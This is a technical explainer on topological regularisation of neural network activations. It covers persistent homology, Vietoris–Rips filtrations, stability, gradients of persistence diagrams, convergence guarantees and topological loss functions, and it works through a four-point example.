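# Topological regularisation of neural network representations

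## How the shape of a set of activations is measured

Topological regularisation methods train neural networks with an objective that depends partly on the shape of the network's internal representations. Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into a new vector, called its activation, and passes it on. Many inputs produce many activations at each layer, which can be treated as a cloud of points in space. These points may form separate clumps, a ring, or no clear shape. Topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, provides ways to count the clumps and rings. During training, a topological regulariser computes a graded version of this count and uses it to add a term to the loss, the number that training reduces, so that the cloud moves towards a shape the designer wants.

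Researchers usually measure the shape of a set of activations with persistent homology, a method that mathematicians and computer scientists developed in the 1990s and early 2000s to study data of any kind. Its use in loss functions is more recent. *Persistence-based topological optimization* (Carrière, Ike and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the basic way of computing gradients to work by Gameiro, Hiraoka and Obayashi in 2016. Researchers also apply persistent homology to unregularised networks to find out what shape their activations have.

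### From a network to a cloud of points

Write $h_\ell(x)$ for the vector that layer $\ell$ computes for an input $x$. The activation cloud of that layer for the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is the set

$$X=\{h_\ell(x_1),\dots,h_\ell(x_n)\}\subset\mathbb{R}^D,$$

together with a rule for the distance between any two of its points. The dimension $D$ is the width of the layer, typically 4,096 in the language models that Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, examined. A network does not come with one such cloud. Whoever makes the measurement has to pick the inputs, the layer, the vector that stands for each input, the distance and any rescaling, and a different pick can give a different shape.

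In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) followed four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a narrower purpose. At each checkpoint, they ran the model on three fixed sets of 250 prompts each and kept one vector per prompt at each of five evenly spaced layers. Each prompt set therefore gave a cloud of 250 points at each layer, and they used Euclidean distance between the points.

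A language model computes a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt, so how clearly a structure shows up can depend on which tokens are used, even within the same layer of the same model. Malhotra and colleagues used the vector at the last token. Fay and colleagues did too, on the grounds that it combines information from the whole input. When Malhotra and colleagues instead pooled the last 16 tokens of each prompt, they found much weaker differences between models they had fine-tuned towards helpfulness, harmlessness or a mixture of the two.

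Shifting or rotating a whole cloud leaves all Euclidean distances unchanged, but doubling every vector doubles every distance and therefore every number that persistent homology returns. Dividing each vector by its own length is a more drastic step, because it puts all points on a sphere and can change which of them are neighbours. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, centre and normalise each cloud before measuring it. Without a convention like this, a comparison between two layers, or between two stages of training, may mostly reflect a change in the size of the vectors.

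Large clouds take a lot of computation to process, so researchers often measure many random subsets instead. Fay and colleagues drew 64 subsets of 4,096 vectors for each condition and layer. Malhotra and colleagues drew 64 subsets of 160 vectors from each cloud of 250. Because each subset of 160 contains most of its cloud, the subsets overlap heavily, and Malhotra and colleagues found that treating them as independent observations greatly inflates statistical significance.

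The word "topology" is also applied to several objects that are easy to confuse with the activation cloud. A network's weights are its trained parameters and are the same for every input, whereas its activations exist only once an input has passed through it; the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) covers work on both. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another, and a penalty on its topology acts in the space of inputs. The topology of outputs concerns what a model produces. For example, Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, build a complex from the words that occur together in a model's sentences. "Topological" networks that take graphs or complexes as input pass information along connections already present in the data, but they do not necessarily measure or constrain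 the shape of their own activations.

### Complexes and filtrations

Topologically, a finite set of $n$ points is just $n$ separate pieces, so measuring its shape requires connecting the points. The standard way is to build a simplicial complex, a collection of points, edges, triangles, tetrahedra and their higher-dimensional equivalents, all called simplices. If a simplex belongs to the complex, so does every face of it. For example, a complex that contains a triangle must also contain its three edges and three corners.

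Which points to connect depends on a distance threshold, and no threshold is obviously right. With a small one everything remains separate; with a large one everything merges. Persistent homology avoids the decision by using all thresholds. A filtration is a growing sequence of complexes indexed by a scale $t$, in which whatever is present at one scale remains present at every larger one. In the Vietoris–Rips filtration, a group of points $\sigma$ becomes a simplex once $t$ reaches its largest pairwise distance:

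$$f(\sigma)=\max_{x,y\in\sigma} d(x,y).$$

An edge enters the filtration at its own length, and a triangle enters at the length of its longest side. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) uses this convention. Other works, including that of Carrière and colleagues, halve the scale, so an edge enters at half its length. *Delaunay-Rips filtration* (2025) explains that they do this because half the length is the radius at which balls around the two points first touch, which matches the scale of the Čech filtration, another common construction. Births and deaths differ by a factor of two between the conventions, which can mislead anyone comparing published numbers.

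The Čech filtration connects a group of points when the balls around them have a common point. It is more closely tied to the shape underlying the data than the Vietoris–Rips filtration is, but checking whether many balls intersect soon becomes impractical as the dimension rises. The Vietoris–Rips filtration needs only the pairwise distances, so the dimension affects only the work needed to compute each distance. This is a large advantage for point clouds in thousands of dimensions.

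A filtration does not have to come from distances. Kapulkin and Kershaw read a text one sentence at a time and add a simplex whose vertices are that sentence's words, so the scale is the position in the text. They chose this partly because they were dissatisfied with Vietoris–Rips analysis of embedded reasoning steps, which in their view depends on the choice of embedding and often leaves it unclear what a hole means. Their criticism is about text embeddings, but it applies almost as strongly to activation clouds, whose analysis involves at least as many choices.

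### Counting pieces, loops and cavities

Homology counts the features of a complex separately in each dimension. $H_0$ concerns connected components, $H_1$ loops, and $H_2$ enclosed cavities. The counts are called Betti numbers. The surface of a ring doughnut, for example, has one component, two independent loops (one around the tube, one around the central hole) and one cavity, so $\beta_0=1$, $\beta_1=2$ and $\beta_2=1$.

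The definition rests on boundaries. The boundary of an edge is its two endpoints, and the boundary of a triangle is its three edges. Add simplices together with the rule that anything which occurs twice cancels. A closed path of edges then has no boundary, because each corner on it occurs as the end of two edges; such a combination is a cycle. Some cycles merely run around a patch of triangles, and these should not count as holes. The homology group therefore treats two cycles as the same when their difference is the boundary of something one dimension higher:

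$$H_p=\frac{\text{cycles of dimension }p}{\text{boundaries of simplices of dimension }p+1}.$$

The number of independent elements that survive is $\beta_p$. Computing $H_0$ requires only points and edges, while $H_1$ also requires triangles. *HOLE* (2025), a tool that displays how a network's activations cluster, computes only $H_0$, so it builds no triangles. This is a considerable saving, because a cloud of 250 points has 31,125 possible edges and more than 2.5 million possible triangles.

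Persistent homology follows these features through the filtration. Each has a birth, the scale at which it appears, and a death, the scale at which it disappears. A component dies when it merges with another, and a loop dies when triangles fill it in. The list of (birth, death) pairs is the persistence diagram, which can be plotted as points in the plane. All the points lie above the diagonal line where birth equals death, and a point's height above that line, death minus birth, is the feature's persistence. The same list can also be drawn as a set of horizontal bars, called a barcode.

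### Four points

A very small cloud shows the whole procedure. Suppose that a layer with two units gives the following activations for four inputs:

$$A=(0,0),\quad B=(3,0),\quad C=(3,4),\quad D=(0,4.5).$$

The six distances, in increasing order, are AB = 3, CD = 3.041, BC = 4, DA = 4.5, AC = 5 and BD = 5.408. As the scale grows, the complex fills up as follows.

| Scale | What enters | Components | Loops |
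|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | points A, B, C, D | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | edge AB | 3 | 0 |
| 3.041 | edge CD | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | edge BC | 1 | 0 |
| 4.5 | edge DA | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | edge AC, triangles ABC and ACD | 1 | 0 |
| 5.408 | edge BD and all remaining simplices | 1 | 0 |

All four components have birth 0. AB joins two of them, CD joins the other two, and BC joins the resulting pairs, so the finite $H_0$ deaths are 3, 3.041 and 4. The remaining component never dies, so its entry in the diagram is $(0,\infty)$, which losses usually omit. When DA enters at 4.5, both its ends already belong to the same component, so it closes the loop A–B–C–D–A.

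The loop lasts until 5. At that scale the diagonal AC appears, and with it the triangles ABC and ACD, whose longest side it is. In the arithmetic of boundaries, the two triangles together have the boundary

$$(AB+BC+AC)+(AC+CD+DA)=AB+BC+CD+DA,$$

since AC occurs twice and cancels. The loop has become the edge of a filled patch and no longer counts. Its entry in the $H_1$ diagram is $(4.5,5)$, with persistence 0.5. (AC and BD also close loops of their own, but triangles fill these at the very same scale. Such features have zero persistence, and the diagram omits them.)

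Every new edge either merges two components or closes a loop. Kruskal's algorithm goes through the edges from shortest to longest and keeps only those that merge components. This produces the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges with the smallest total length that connects all the points. The finite $H_0$ deaths are therefore the edge lengths of that tree, here AB, CD and BC, with a total of 10.041.

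The example also shows how much $H_0$ leaves out. Four points on a straight line with gaps of 3, 4 and 3.041 have the same $H_0$ diagram as A, B, C and D, although the line has no loop. The $H_1$ diagram does distinguish the two arrangements, but it too keeps only a few of the distances. The lengths of DA and AC determine the loop's birth and death, and BD could have any length above 5 without changing the diagram.

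### Which features mean something

Researchers usually treat features far from the diagonal as real structure and features close to it as noise or accidents of sampling. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it is not a test. Malhotra and colleagues computed the diagram of a random cloud, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same number of points and the same dimension as their activation clouds, and found about 238 loops. A count of several hundred loops in a language model's activations is therefore not evidence of structure until it is compared with a similar baseline. Malhotra and colleagues drew their own conclusions from how many summary statistics changed together over training.

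A loop is much easier to interpret when the task itself is cyclic. Tang and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Given two numbers below a prime $p$, the network must return the remainder of their sum after division by $p$. Networks trained on this task often "grok": they first memorise the training examples and only much later, rather abruptly, begin to answer new ones correctly. For $p=197$, the persistence of the most prominent loop in a transformer's token embeddings stayed near 0.08 during memorisation and rose to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the network began to generalise.

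Token embeddings are a borderline case between weights and activations. They are rows of a weight matrix, but each row is also the vector that the network looks up when it reads the corresponding number. In a simpler feed-forward network, the most prominent loop grew further in the activations of the third hidden layer, to between 0.4 and 0.5. When Tang and colleagues scrambled enough of the training labels to prevent generalisation, the signature disappeared, which suggests it was not just a by-product of long training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits without the built-in cycle of modular addition, the topology was more diffuse and harder to interpret. The success with modular addition owes a good deal to knowing in advance which shape to expect.

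A diagram must also be converted into another form before statistical analysis, because two diagrams may contain different numbers of points and there is no natural way to add or average them like vectors. Fay and colleagues reduce each diagram to 41 numbers, including the average birth and death, the number of features and the total persistence. They also include ratios of birth to death, which do not depend on the overall scale of the cloud. In the four-point example, the loop has a ratio of 0.9. If all coordinates grow tenfold, its persistence rises from 0.5 to 5 but the ratio stays the same.

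### Stability

Rounding, a slightly different prompt or one more step of training will shift the activations, and a measurement that changed sharply in response would be useless for both inspection and training. Persistence diagrams are guaranteed to change only slightly when the activations shift slightly, but stating this guarantee precisely requires a distance between diagrams.

The bottleneck distance pairs up the points of two diagrams in the best possible way and reports the worst pair. A point may also pair with the diagonal, which amounts to treating that feature as noise that has no counterpart in the other diagram. In the notation of *Persistent Entropy for Separating Topological Features from Noise in Vietoris-Rips Complexes* (2017), with $\gamma$ ranging over all such pairings,

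$$d_b(\mathrm{Dgm},\mathrm{Dgm}')=\min_{\gamma}\,\max_{a}\,\lVert a-\gamma(a)\rVert_\infty .$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the larger of the change in birth and the change in death. Moving a feature to the diagonal changes it by half its persistence in this norm, because the smallest change that erases it raises the birth and lowers the death until they meet in the middle. One compares diagrams separately in each dimension, matching loops with loops and components with components.

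The stability theorem then has a simple form for clouds. If no point moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the bottleneck distance between the old and the new Vietoris–Rips diagrams is at most $2\varepsilon$. The argument takes three steps:

1. Each edge has two ends, and each end moves by at most $\varepsilon$, so by the triangle inequality no edge length changes by more than $2\varepsilon$.
2. A simplex enters at its longest edge, so no simplex enters more than $2\varepsilon$ earlier or later than before.
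3. A general theorem about filtrations states that when no simplex shifts by more than some amount $\delta$, the diagram moves by at most $\delta$ in bottleneck distance.

Chazal and colleagues prove a broader version that allows the two clouds to have different numbers of points. It bounds the bottleneck distance by twice the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which measures how much the pairwise distances differ under the best matching of one cloud to the other. This bound is tight. It also lends some support to subsampling, because if every discarded point lies within $\varepsilon$ of one that remains, the sample's diagram is within $2\varepsilon$ of the full diagram.

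In the four-point example, raising D by 0.1, to $(0,4.6)$, moves the loop's entry from $(4.5,5)$ to $(4.6,5)$, a change of 0.1, which is within the permitted 0.2. Removing the loop would change the diagram by a bottleneck distance of 0.25, half the loop's persistence, so by the theorem the loop cannot vanish if every point moves by less than 0.125. Raising D by 0.5, to $(0,5)$, is enough to remove it, because the edge DA then has length 5 and enters together with the triangles that fill the loop.

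The guarantee has two limits. Its $\varepsilon$ is the largest displacement of any point, so a single activation that moves a long way weakens the bound for the entire cloud, even if the others don't move. The guarantee also holds only for particular filtrations. The Delaunay–Rips filtration, which reduces computation by using fewer simplices, can give diagrams that change abruptly when points lie in certain special positions. *Delaunay-Rips filtration* illustrates this with a point that crosses a circle.

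### Putting the measurement into the loss

Regularisation, in machine learning generally, means steering a model by something other than its errors on the training examples. A common form penalises large weights, on the theory that a network with smaller ones is less likely to fit noise. Topological regularisation penalises a property of the persistence diagram. Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights and $X_\theta$ for the activation cloud they produce. The loss then has the general form

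$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{topo}}\big(\mathrm{Dgm}(X_\theta)\big).$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, such as the error of a classifier's predictions. $L_{\text{topo}}$ converts the diagram into a number that is low when the cloud has the wanted shape, and the positive weight $\lambda$ sets how much $L_{\text{topo}}$ counts relative to $L_{\text{task}}$. Carrière and colleagues note that practitioners often choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. They also note that the topological term can limit complexity, by penalising diagrams with too many features, or impose a shape that the designer has reason to expect.

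Suppose the designer of the four-point network wants a pronounced loop and sets $L_{\text{topo}}$ to minus the loop's persistence, currently $-0.5$. Lowering D to $(0,4)$ turns the figure into a rectangle with sides 3 and 4. Its loop appears at 4 and disappears at 5, so $L_{\text{topo}}$ falls to $-1$. With $\lambda=0.1$, the topological term in the total loss falls by 0.05, so the move is worthwhile if it raises the task loss by less than that. Training a real network involves the same trade-off across many points at once. The optimiser can move the points only by adjusting the weights, and to do that it needs the derivative of each birth and death with respect to the points' positions.

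## How a persistence diagram is differentiated

A persistence diagram has a derivative even though it is computed by discrete steps, which are sorting edges, merging components and matching loops with the triangles that fill them. The sorting and matching depend only on the order of the edge lengths, and a small enough movement of the points does not change that order. Until the order changes, the diagram consists of the lengths of the same few edges, and these lengths vary smoothly with the points.

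Carrière, Chazal and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing persistent homology based functions*, split the computation into two stages. The algorithm first goes through all simplices in the order they enter the filtration. Each simplex either creates a feature or ends one, and the algorithm pairs each simplex that ends a feature with the simplex that created that feature. It then looks up the scales at which the paired simplices enter, which are the births and deaths.

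In the four-point example, edge DA creates the loop, and the loop ends when the algorithm processes the second of the triangles ABC and ACD. The order of the triangles changes which one is paired with DA but not the diagram, because both enter at the length of AC. DA and AC are therefore the loop's critical edges, meaning the edges whose lengths set its birth and death. A component is always born at 0, so it has only one critical edge, the minimum spanning tree edge that merges it into another component.

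### From edge lengths to weights

Write $z_k=h_\ell(x_k)$ for the activation of the $k$-th input. If a critical edge joins $z_u$ and $z_v$, its length $r=\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert$ has the derivatives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_u}=\frac{z_u-z_v}{\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert},\qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_v}=-\frac{z_u-z_v}{\lVert z_u-z_v\rVert},$$

and its derivative with respect to every other activation is zero. Both vectors have length one and point outwards along the edge. Pulling one end directly away from the other lengthens the edge at the same rate, while a small sideways movement has almost no effect. Leygonie, Oudot and Tillmann (2019), in *A Framework for Differential Calculus on Persistence Barcodes*, derive this formula for the Vietoris–Rips filtration. Under the convention that halves the scale, every derivative is half as large, although the gradient printed in the 2026 survey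 by Carrière and colleagues omits the factor.

The rest is the chain rule. Let feature $i$ have birth $b_i$ and death $d_i$. The gradient of the topological loss at activation $k$ is

$$g_k=\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{topo}}}{\partial b_i}\frac{\partial b_i}{\partial z_k}+\frac{\partial L_{\text{topo}}}{\partial d_i}\frac{\partial d_i}{\partial z_k}\right),$$

and the gradient with respect to the network's weights is

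$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{topo}}=\sum_k\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top} g_k .$$

Backpropagation already computes products of this second kind during training by passing derivatives backwards through the layers. The topological term enters at layer $\ell$ and acts only on the weights that feed into layer $\ell$, since weights in later layers do not affect $z_k$ and so have zero gradient from this term.

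A program can run the pairing algorithm as ordinary code, without differentiating it, to find which entries of the distance matrix are critical. It then reads those entries from a copy of the matrix whose derivatives the deep-learning library tracks. Carrière and colleagues (2020) describe the diagram as a rearrangement of the list of entry scales, so each of its partial derivatives with respect to those scales is either 0 or 1. In *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning*, Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues (2020) released an extension of this kind for PyTorch, a deep-learning library.

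### The four points in motion

Suppose again that the designer wants a pronounced loop and sets the loss to minus its persistence. Gradient descent on this loss increases the persistence, which is the death minus the birth, $|AC|-|DA|=0.5$. Differentiating this difference gives the following gradient.

| Point | From the death edge AC | From the birth edge DA | Gradient of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
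| A | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The gradient moves A and C apart, which delays the loop's death, and moves D and A closer together, which makes its birth earlier. Adding 0.1 times the gradient to each point raises the persistence from 0.5 to 0.740. The squared length of the gradient is 2.4, so the derivative predicts a rise of 0.24, which matches the actual rise to three decimal places.

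B is not an endpoint of either critical edge, so its gradient is zero. In a real network B would probably move anyway, because the optimiser changes weights that all inputs share. The gradient at the activations only measures how the loss responds to each of them, while the network determines which combinations of movements are possible.

A loss that depends on a single loop has a non-zero gradient at no more than four activations, however large the point cloud. Carrière and colleagues blame this sparsity for slow and erratic convergence, and several newer methods spread the gradient over more points. A loss that sums all the $H_0$ deaths depends on every point, since every point is an endpoint of some edge in the minimum spanning tree.

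Near the starting configuration, the persistence of the loop equals the shorter diagonal minus the longest side:

$$\min(|AC|,|BD|)-\max(|AB|,|BC|,|CD|,|DA|).$$

Two more steps of the same size, with the gradient recomputed each time, show why this matters.

| Steps taken | Shorter diagonal | Longest side | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AC = 5.000 | DA = 4.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | AC = 5.120 | DA = 4.380 | 0.740 |
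| 2 | AC = 5.241 | DA = 4.261 | 0.980 |
| 3 | BD = 5.164 | BC = 4.242 | 0.922 |

The third step lowers the persistence, although it follows the gradient exactly. During that step AC becomes longer than BD, so BD now sets the death, and DA becomes shorter than BC, so BC now sets the birth. If AC and DA had remained the critical edges, the persistence would have reached 1.219. The gradient is now zero at A, which had moved at every step, and about (0.62, 0.19) at B, which had not moved.

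### Ties and strata

Four points in the plane have eight coordinates, so each cloud of four is a point in an eight-dimensional space. The six edges between the four points form 15 pairs. For each pair, the clouds in which both edges have the same length form a surface in this space. The 15 surfaces divide the space into regions, the top-dimensional strata, within which the order of the edges by length is constant. Inside each region, every birth and death is the length of a fixed edge, which is a smooth function of the coordinates as long as the edge's two ends don't coincide. The surfaces and their intersections form the lower-dimensional strata.

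Leygonie and colleagues prove that clouds with no coinciding points and no tied distances form an open and dense set. This means that an arbitrarily small nudge can remove any ties, and a cloud without ties stays that way under any sufficiently small nudge. A similar result holds with the network's weights as the parameters, provided that the entry scales depend continuously on the weights, and smoothly on an open and dense set of them. The stability theorem, combined with Rademacher's theorem on functions with a bounded rate of change, already implies that persistence-based losses are differentiable almost everywhere. Leygonie and colleagues wanted a stronger result because Rademacher's theorem gives no formula for the derivative and does not ensure that one exists throughout a neighbourhood of the current weights.

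Many ties are harmless. When AB and CD have the same length, for instance, nothing happens to the loop, since neither edge sets its birth or death. A tie between the diagonals does produce a kink. Starting from the original four points, raise B and C together by a height $h$, which leaves DA as the longest side. The persistence is then

$$p(h)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{9+(4+h)^2}-4.5 & \text{for } h\le 0.25,\\[2pt] \sqrt{9+(4.5-h)^2}-4.5 & \text{for } h\ge 0.25.\end{cases}$$

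It rises to 0.702 at $h=0.25$, where the diagonals are equal in length, and then falls. Its slope is 0.817 just before that point and −0.817 just after, so it has no derivative there.

The Clarke subdifferential replaces the missing derivative with a set. To construct it at a point $\theta$, take every limit of ordinary gradients along sequences that approach $\theta$, and fill in everything between those limits:

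$$\partial L(\theta)=\operatorname{conv}\Big\{\lim_{j\to\infty}\nabla L(\theta_j)\;:\;\theta_j\to\theta,\ L\text{ differentiable at }\theta_j\Big\}.$$

The elements of the Clarke subdifferential are called Clarke subgradients. Where the loss is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary gradient. For $p(h)$ at $h=0.25$, the subdifferential is the whole interval from −0.817 to 0.817. A point is critical if its subdifferential contains zero, which generalises the condition that the gradient is zero. Therefore $h=0.25$ is a critical point of $p$.

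Software has to return a single vector even at a tie. Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues break ties either by a fixed rule or at random, and each way of breaking them selects one subgradient. Exact ties are rare in practice, but optimisation steps that jump across them are not. A cloud of 250 points has about 484 million pairs of edges that could tie. Most of these ties do not affect the features in the loss, but the optimiser has no advance information about those that do.

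### Diagrams as vectors

The first researchers to differentiate a Vietoris–Rips diagram were interested in glass. In *Continuation of Point Clouds via Persistence Diagrams* (2015), Gameiro, Hiraoka and Obayashi started from earlier work on the atomic structure of silica, in which the $H_1$ diagram of the atoms' positions contained curves that distinguished the amorphous state from the liquid and crystalline ones. They wanted to know how the atoms would have to move for the diagram to shift off such a curve. (The survey's date for their work, 2016, is that of the journal version.)

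Finding a point cloud that is near a given one and has a target persistence diagram is an inverse problem. Gameiro and colleagues wrote the births and deaths as a single vector, drew a straight line from the current vector to the target, and divided the line into short segments. For each segment they solved for a new cloud with the Newton–Raphson method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation of the equations. They called this a continuation method, after a technique in the study of dynamical systems.

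Suppose the target for the loop in the four-point example is $(4.4,5.1)$ instead of $(4.5,5)$. The smallest movement that reaches this target in the linear approximation is one-twelfth of the gradient in the first table. It puts the loop at about $(4.4003,5.1002)$, so a second Newton step would make only a tiny correction.

Many point clouds can share a diagram, so Gameiro and colleagues looked for the cloud closest to the previous one. There may also be no cloud with the target diagram, and the researchers had no general test for this, so they ran the method and, if it failed to converge, investigated why. Regularisation avoids part of the difficulty because a topological loss only has to fall, not reach a particular diagram.

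Over the next few years, other groups built persistence into objectives for classification, image segmentation, shape matching and surface reconstruction, each working out its own conditions for a derivative to exist. Leygonie and colleagues replaced these conditions with a single framework. The usual definition of a derivative requires subtracting one diagram from another, which makes no sense because a diagram is an unordered list whose length can change. They solved this problem by generalising the vectors of Gameiro and colleagues.

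Choose an order for the features and collect their scales in a single vector: first the births of those that die, then their deaths in the same order, and last the births of those that never die,

$$w=(b_1,\dots,b_m,\;d_1,\dots,d_m,\;e_1,\dots,e_n).$$

A map $Q$ turns this vector back into a diagram by forgetting the order and discarding pairs with equal birth and death. Now let $B$ be the function that takes the parameters to a diagram. It counts as differentiable at $\theta$ if, in some neighbourhood of $\theta$, there is a differentiable vector-valued function $\tilde B$ with $B=Q\circ\tilde B$. Such a function is a lift of $B$. A loss $V$ counts as differentiable at a diagram if $V\circ Q$ is differentiable near every vector that represents the diagram. The composition is then

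$$V\circ B=(V\circ Q)\circ\tilde B,$$

and both functions on the right are ordinary functions between vector spaces, to which the ordinary chain rule applies.

The lift is not unique. Listing the features in a different order, or adding a pair with equal birth and death, would change the derivative of $\tilde B$ but not that of $V\circ B$, because $V\circ B$ does not involve the lift. This formally justifies what programmers were already doing when they stored a diagram as an array and differentiated through it.

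The framework also separates kinks that arise in turning points into a diagram from kinks that arise in computing the loss from that diagram. The sum of all finite persistences, for example, is a linear function of the vector and hence smooth at every diagram, so any kinks in a loss built on it must come from the first step. Other losses add kinks in the second step.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

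Textbook proofs that gradient descent converges usually assume that the gradient varies smoothly, which fails at every kink. In their 2020 paper, Carrière and colleagues obtained a guarantee for persistence-based losses from a more general result by Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*. The optimiser updates the parameters by

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k(g_k+\zeta_k),\qquad g_k\in\partial L(\theta_k),$$

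where $\alpha_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$ and $\zeta_k$ is random noise. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The loss is locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any point it changes at a bounded rate, and it is definable. Definability is a technical property that excludes functions with infinitely many wiggles in a bounded region.
2. The learning rates are non-negative, with $\sum_k\alpha_k=\infty$ and $\sum_k\alpha_k^2<\infty$.
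3. With probability one, the parameters $\theta_k$ remain in a bounded region.
4. Given everything that happened before step $k$, the noise averages to zero, and its variance is below a limit that may depend on $\theta_k$ but is bounded on bounded regions.

Under these conditions, with probability one, the values $L(\theta_k)$ converge and every limit point of the sequence $\theta_k$ is a critical point of $L$. A limit point is one that the sequence keeps coming arbitrarily close to. The parameters need not converge.

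Definability is the easiest condition to satisfy. Distances, maxima, polynomials, exponentials and finite combinations of them are all definable, so the Vietoris–Rips filtration and many networks are too. Learning rates of $1/k$ meet the second condition, but a constant learning rate does not, because the sum of its squares is infinite.

Carrière and colleagues considered boundedness usually easy to check, but *Differentiability and Optimization of Multiparameter Persistent Homology* (2024), which extends the theory to filtrations with several scales at once, treats it as the harder condition because it depends on how the optimiser behaves and not just on the choice of loss. The second view seems more realistic for a loss that rewards large features. Persistence grows in proportion to the cloud's size, so a loss that rewards only a larger loop can be improved indefinitely by inflating the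 cloud. For the same reason, no cloud that has a loop can be a critical point of the loop's persistence alone.

Carrière and colleagues demonstrated the problem on random points in the unit square. When they used only a loss that rewards persistent loops, some loops grew until the coordinates were far larger than at the start. When they added a penalty on each point's distance from the square, the points formed holes within it and the loss converged. *Differential Calculus and Optimization in Persistence Module Categories* (2024), which extends the calculus to more general algebraic objects, uses a similar penalty on points with a coordinate greater than 1 in absolute value. In a network, the parameters that must remain bounded are the weights, so normalising the activations is not enough by itself.

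The noise condition also needs care, because training normally computes each gradient on a random batch of inputs. If a loss averages over individual inputs, the batch gradient equals the full gradient plus noise with mean zero, but a loss computed from a persistence diagram is not such an average. Any three of the four example points form a triangle that fills as soon as its last edge enters, so a batch of three never has a loop and always gives a zero gradient, even though the full cloud has a loop. Training on batches lowers the average topological loss of a batch, so any guarantee concerns critical points of that average, and the loss of the whole cloud may behave differently.

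Carrière and colleagues note in their survey that, even when all four conditions hold, the theorem gives no rate of convergence and no information about the quality of the critical point. A more recent method, which samples gradients from neighbouring strata, has a bound on the number of steps, but only for reaching an approximate critical point.

A critical point may be useless for the designer's purpose. If D in the four-point example moves up to $(0,5.5)$, DA becomes longer than AC and the loop disappears. It stays gone under any small movement of the points, so the gradient of the loss is zero. The cloud is therefore a critical point even though it has no loop, and descent on this loss alone will not create one. Large clouds rarely start without loops. The random Gaussian cloud that Malhotra and colleagues measured had about 238, and a loss that rewards persistence can enlarge any of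 them, including those unrelated to the task.

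## Which topological quantities serve as losses

The gradient calculation works for any differentiable function of births and deaths, so the designer must choose one. Most losses computed directly from a diagram simplify the cloud, strengthen a chosen feature, pull the diagram towards a target, or bring all components to one scale. Others first convert the diagram into a curve or an image, or replace it with the Euler characteristic, which takes less computation.

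### Simplifying the cloud

In their survey, Carrière and colleagues define total persistence as

$$\operatorname{Pers}=\tfrac12\sum_i(d_i-b_i)^2,$$

where the sum runs over all finite features. (Other authors use the same name for the plain sum of persistences.) The straight-line distance from a feature to the diagonal is $(d_i-b_i)/\sqrt2$, so total persistence is the squared distance from the current diagram to the empty one. Designers use it to discourage overfitting, on the theory that a model which fits noise has more features than it needs.

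The loop in the four-point example contributes 0.125. Gradient descent on its total persistence reverses the movements described in the previous section, so A and C approach each other while D moves away from A. The loop disappears when AC and DA are both about 4.75 long. A plain sum of persistences pulls on a feature with constant strength until the feature is gone, whereas with squared persistences the pull weakens as the feature shrinks, so small features fade slowly.

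Simplicity losses can fall without any change in the shape of the point cloud. Halving every activation, for example, cuts total persistence to a quarter. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, doubling those weights exactly cancels the halving, so the task loss stays the same. Normalising the point cloud before measuring it prevents this.

A variant penalises only features with persistence below a threshold $\tau$, to remove noise and leave large features alone. The loss for a single feature jumps from nearly $\tau$ to 0 as its persistence rises past $\tau$. The gradient does not reflect this jump, and the loss is not locally Lipschitz there, so the convergence theorem does not cover this variant.

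### The Topology Layer family

The software extension that Brüel-Gabrielsson and colleagues released, the Topology Layer, comes with a family of losses controlled by three parameters:

$$\mathcal E(p,q,i_0;\mathrm{PD}_k)=\sum_{i\ge i_0}|d_i-b_i|^p\left(\frac{d_i+b_i}{2}\right)^q.$$

Here $\mathrm{PD}_k$ is the diagram in dimension $k$, with features in order of decreasing persistence. A larger $p$ puts more weight on the most persistent features, and a larger $q$ on those at large scales. The sum leaves out the first $i_0-1$ features. In $H_0$ the first feature is the component that never dies, so setting $i_0=2$ includes all the finite deaths, and $i_0=m+1$ allows $m$ clusters. On the four points, the family gives the following values.

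| Loss | Value | Effect of lowering it |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal E(1,0,2;\mathrm{PD}_0)$ | 10.041 | AB, CD and BC all shorten |
| $\mathcal E(1,0,3;\mathrm{PD}_0)$ | 6.041 | AB and CD shorten, leaving two tight pairs |
| $\mathcal E(1,0,1;\mathrm{PD}_1)$ | 0.5 | AC shortens and DA lengthens until the loop disappears |
| $\mathcal E(2,1,1;\mathrm{PD}_1)$ | 1.188 | as above, with slightly more force on AC than on DA |
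| $\mathcal E(1,0,2;\mathrm{PD}_1)$ | 0 | none, since there is no second loop |

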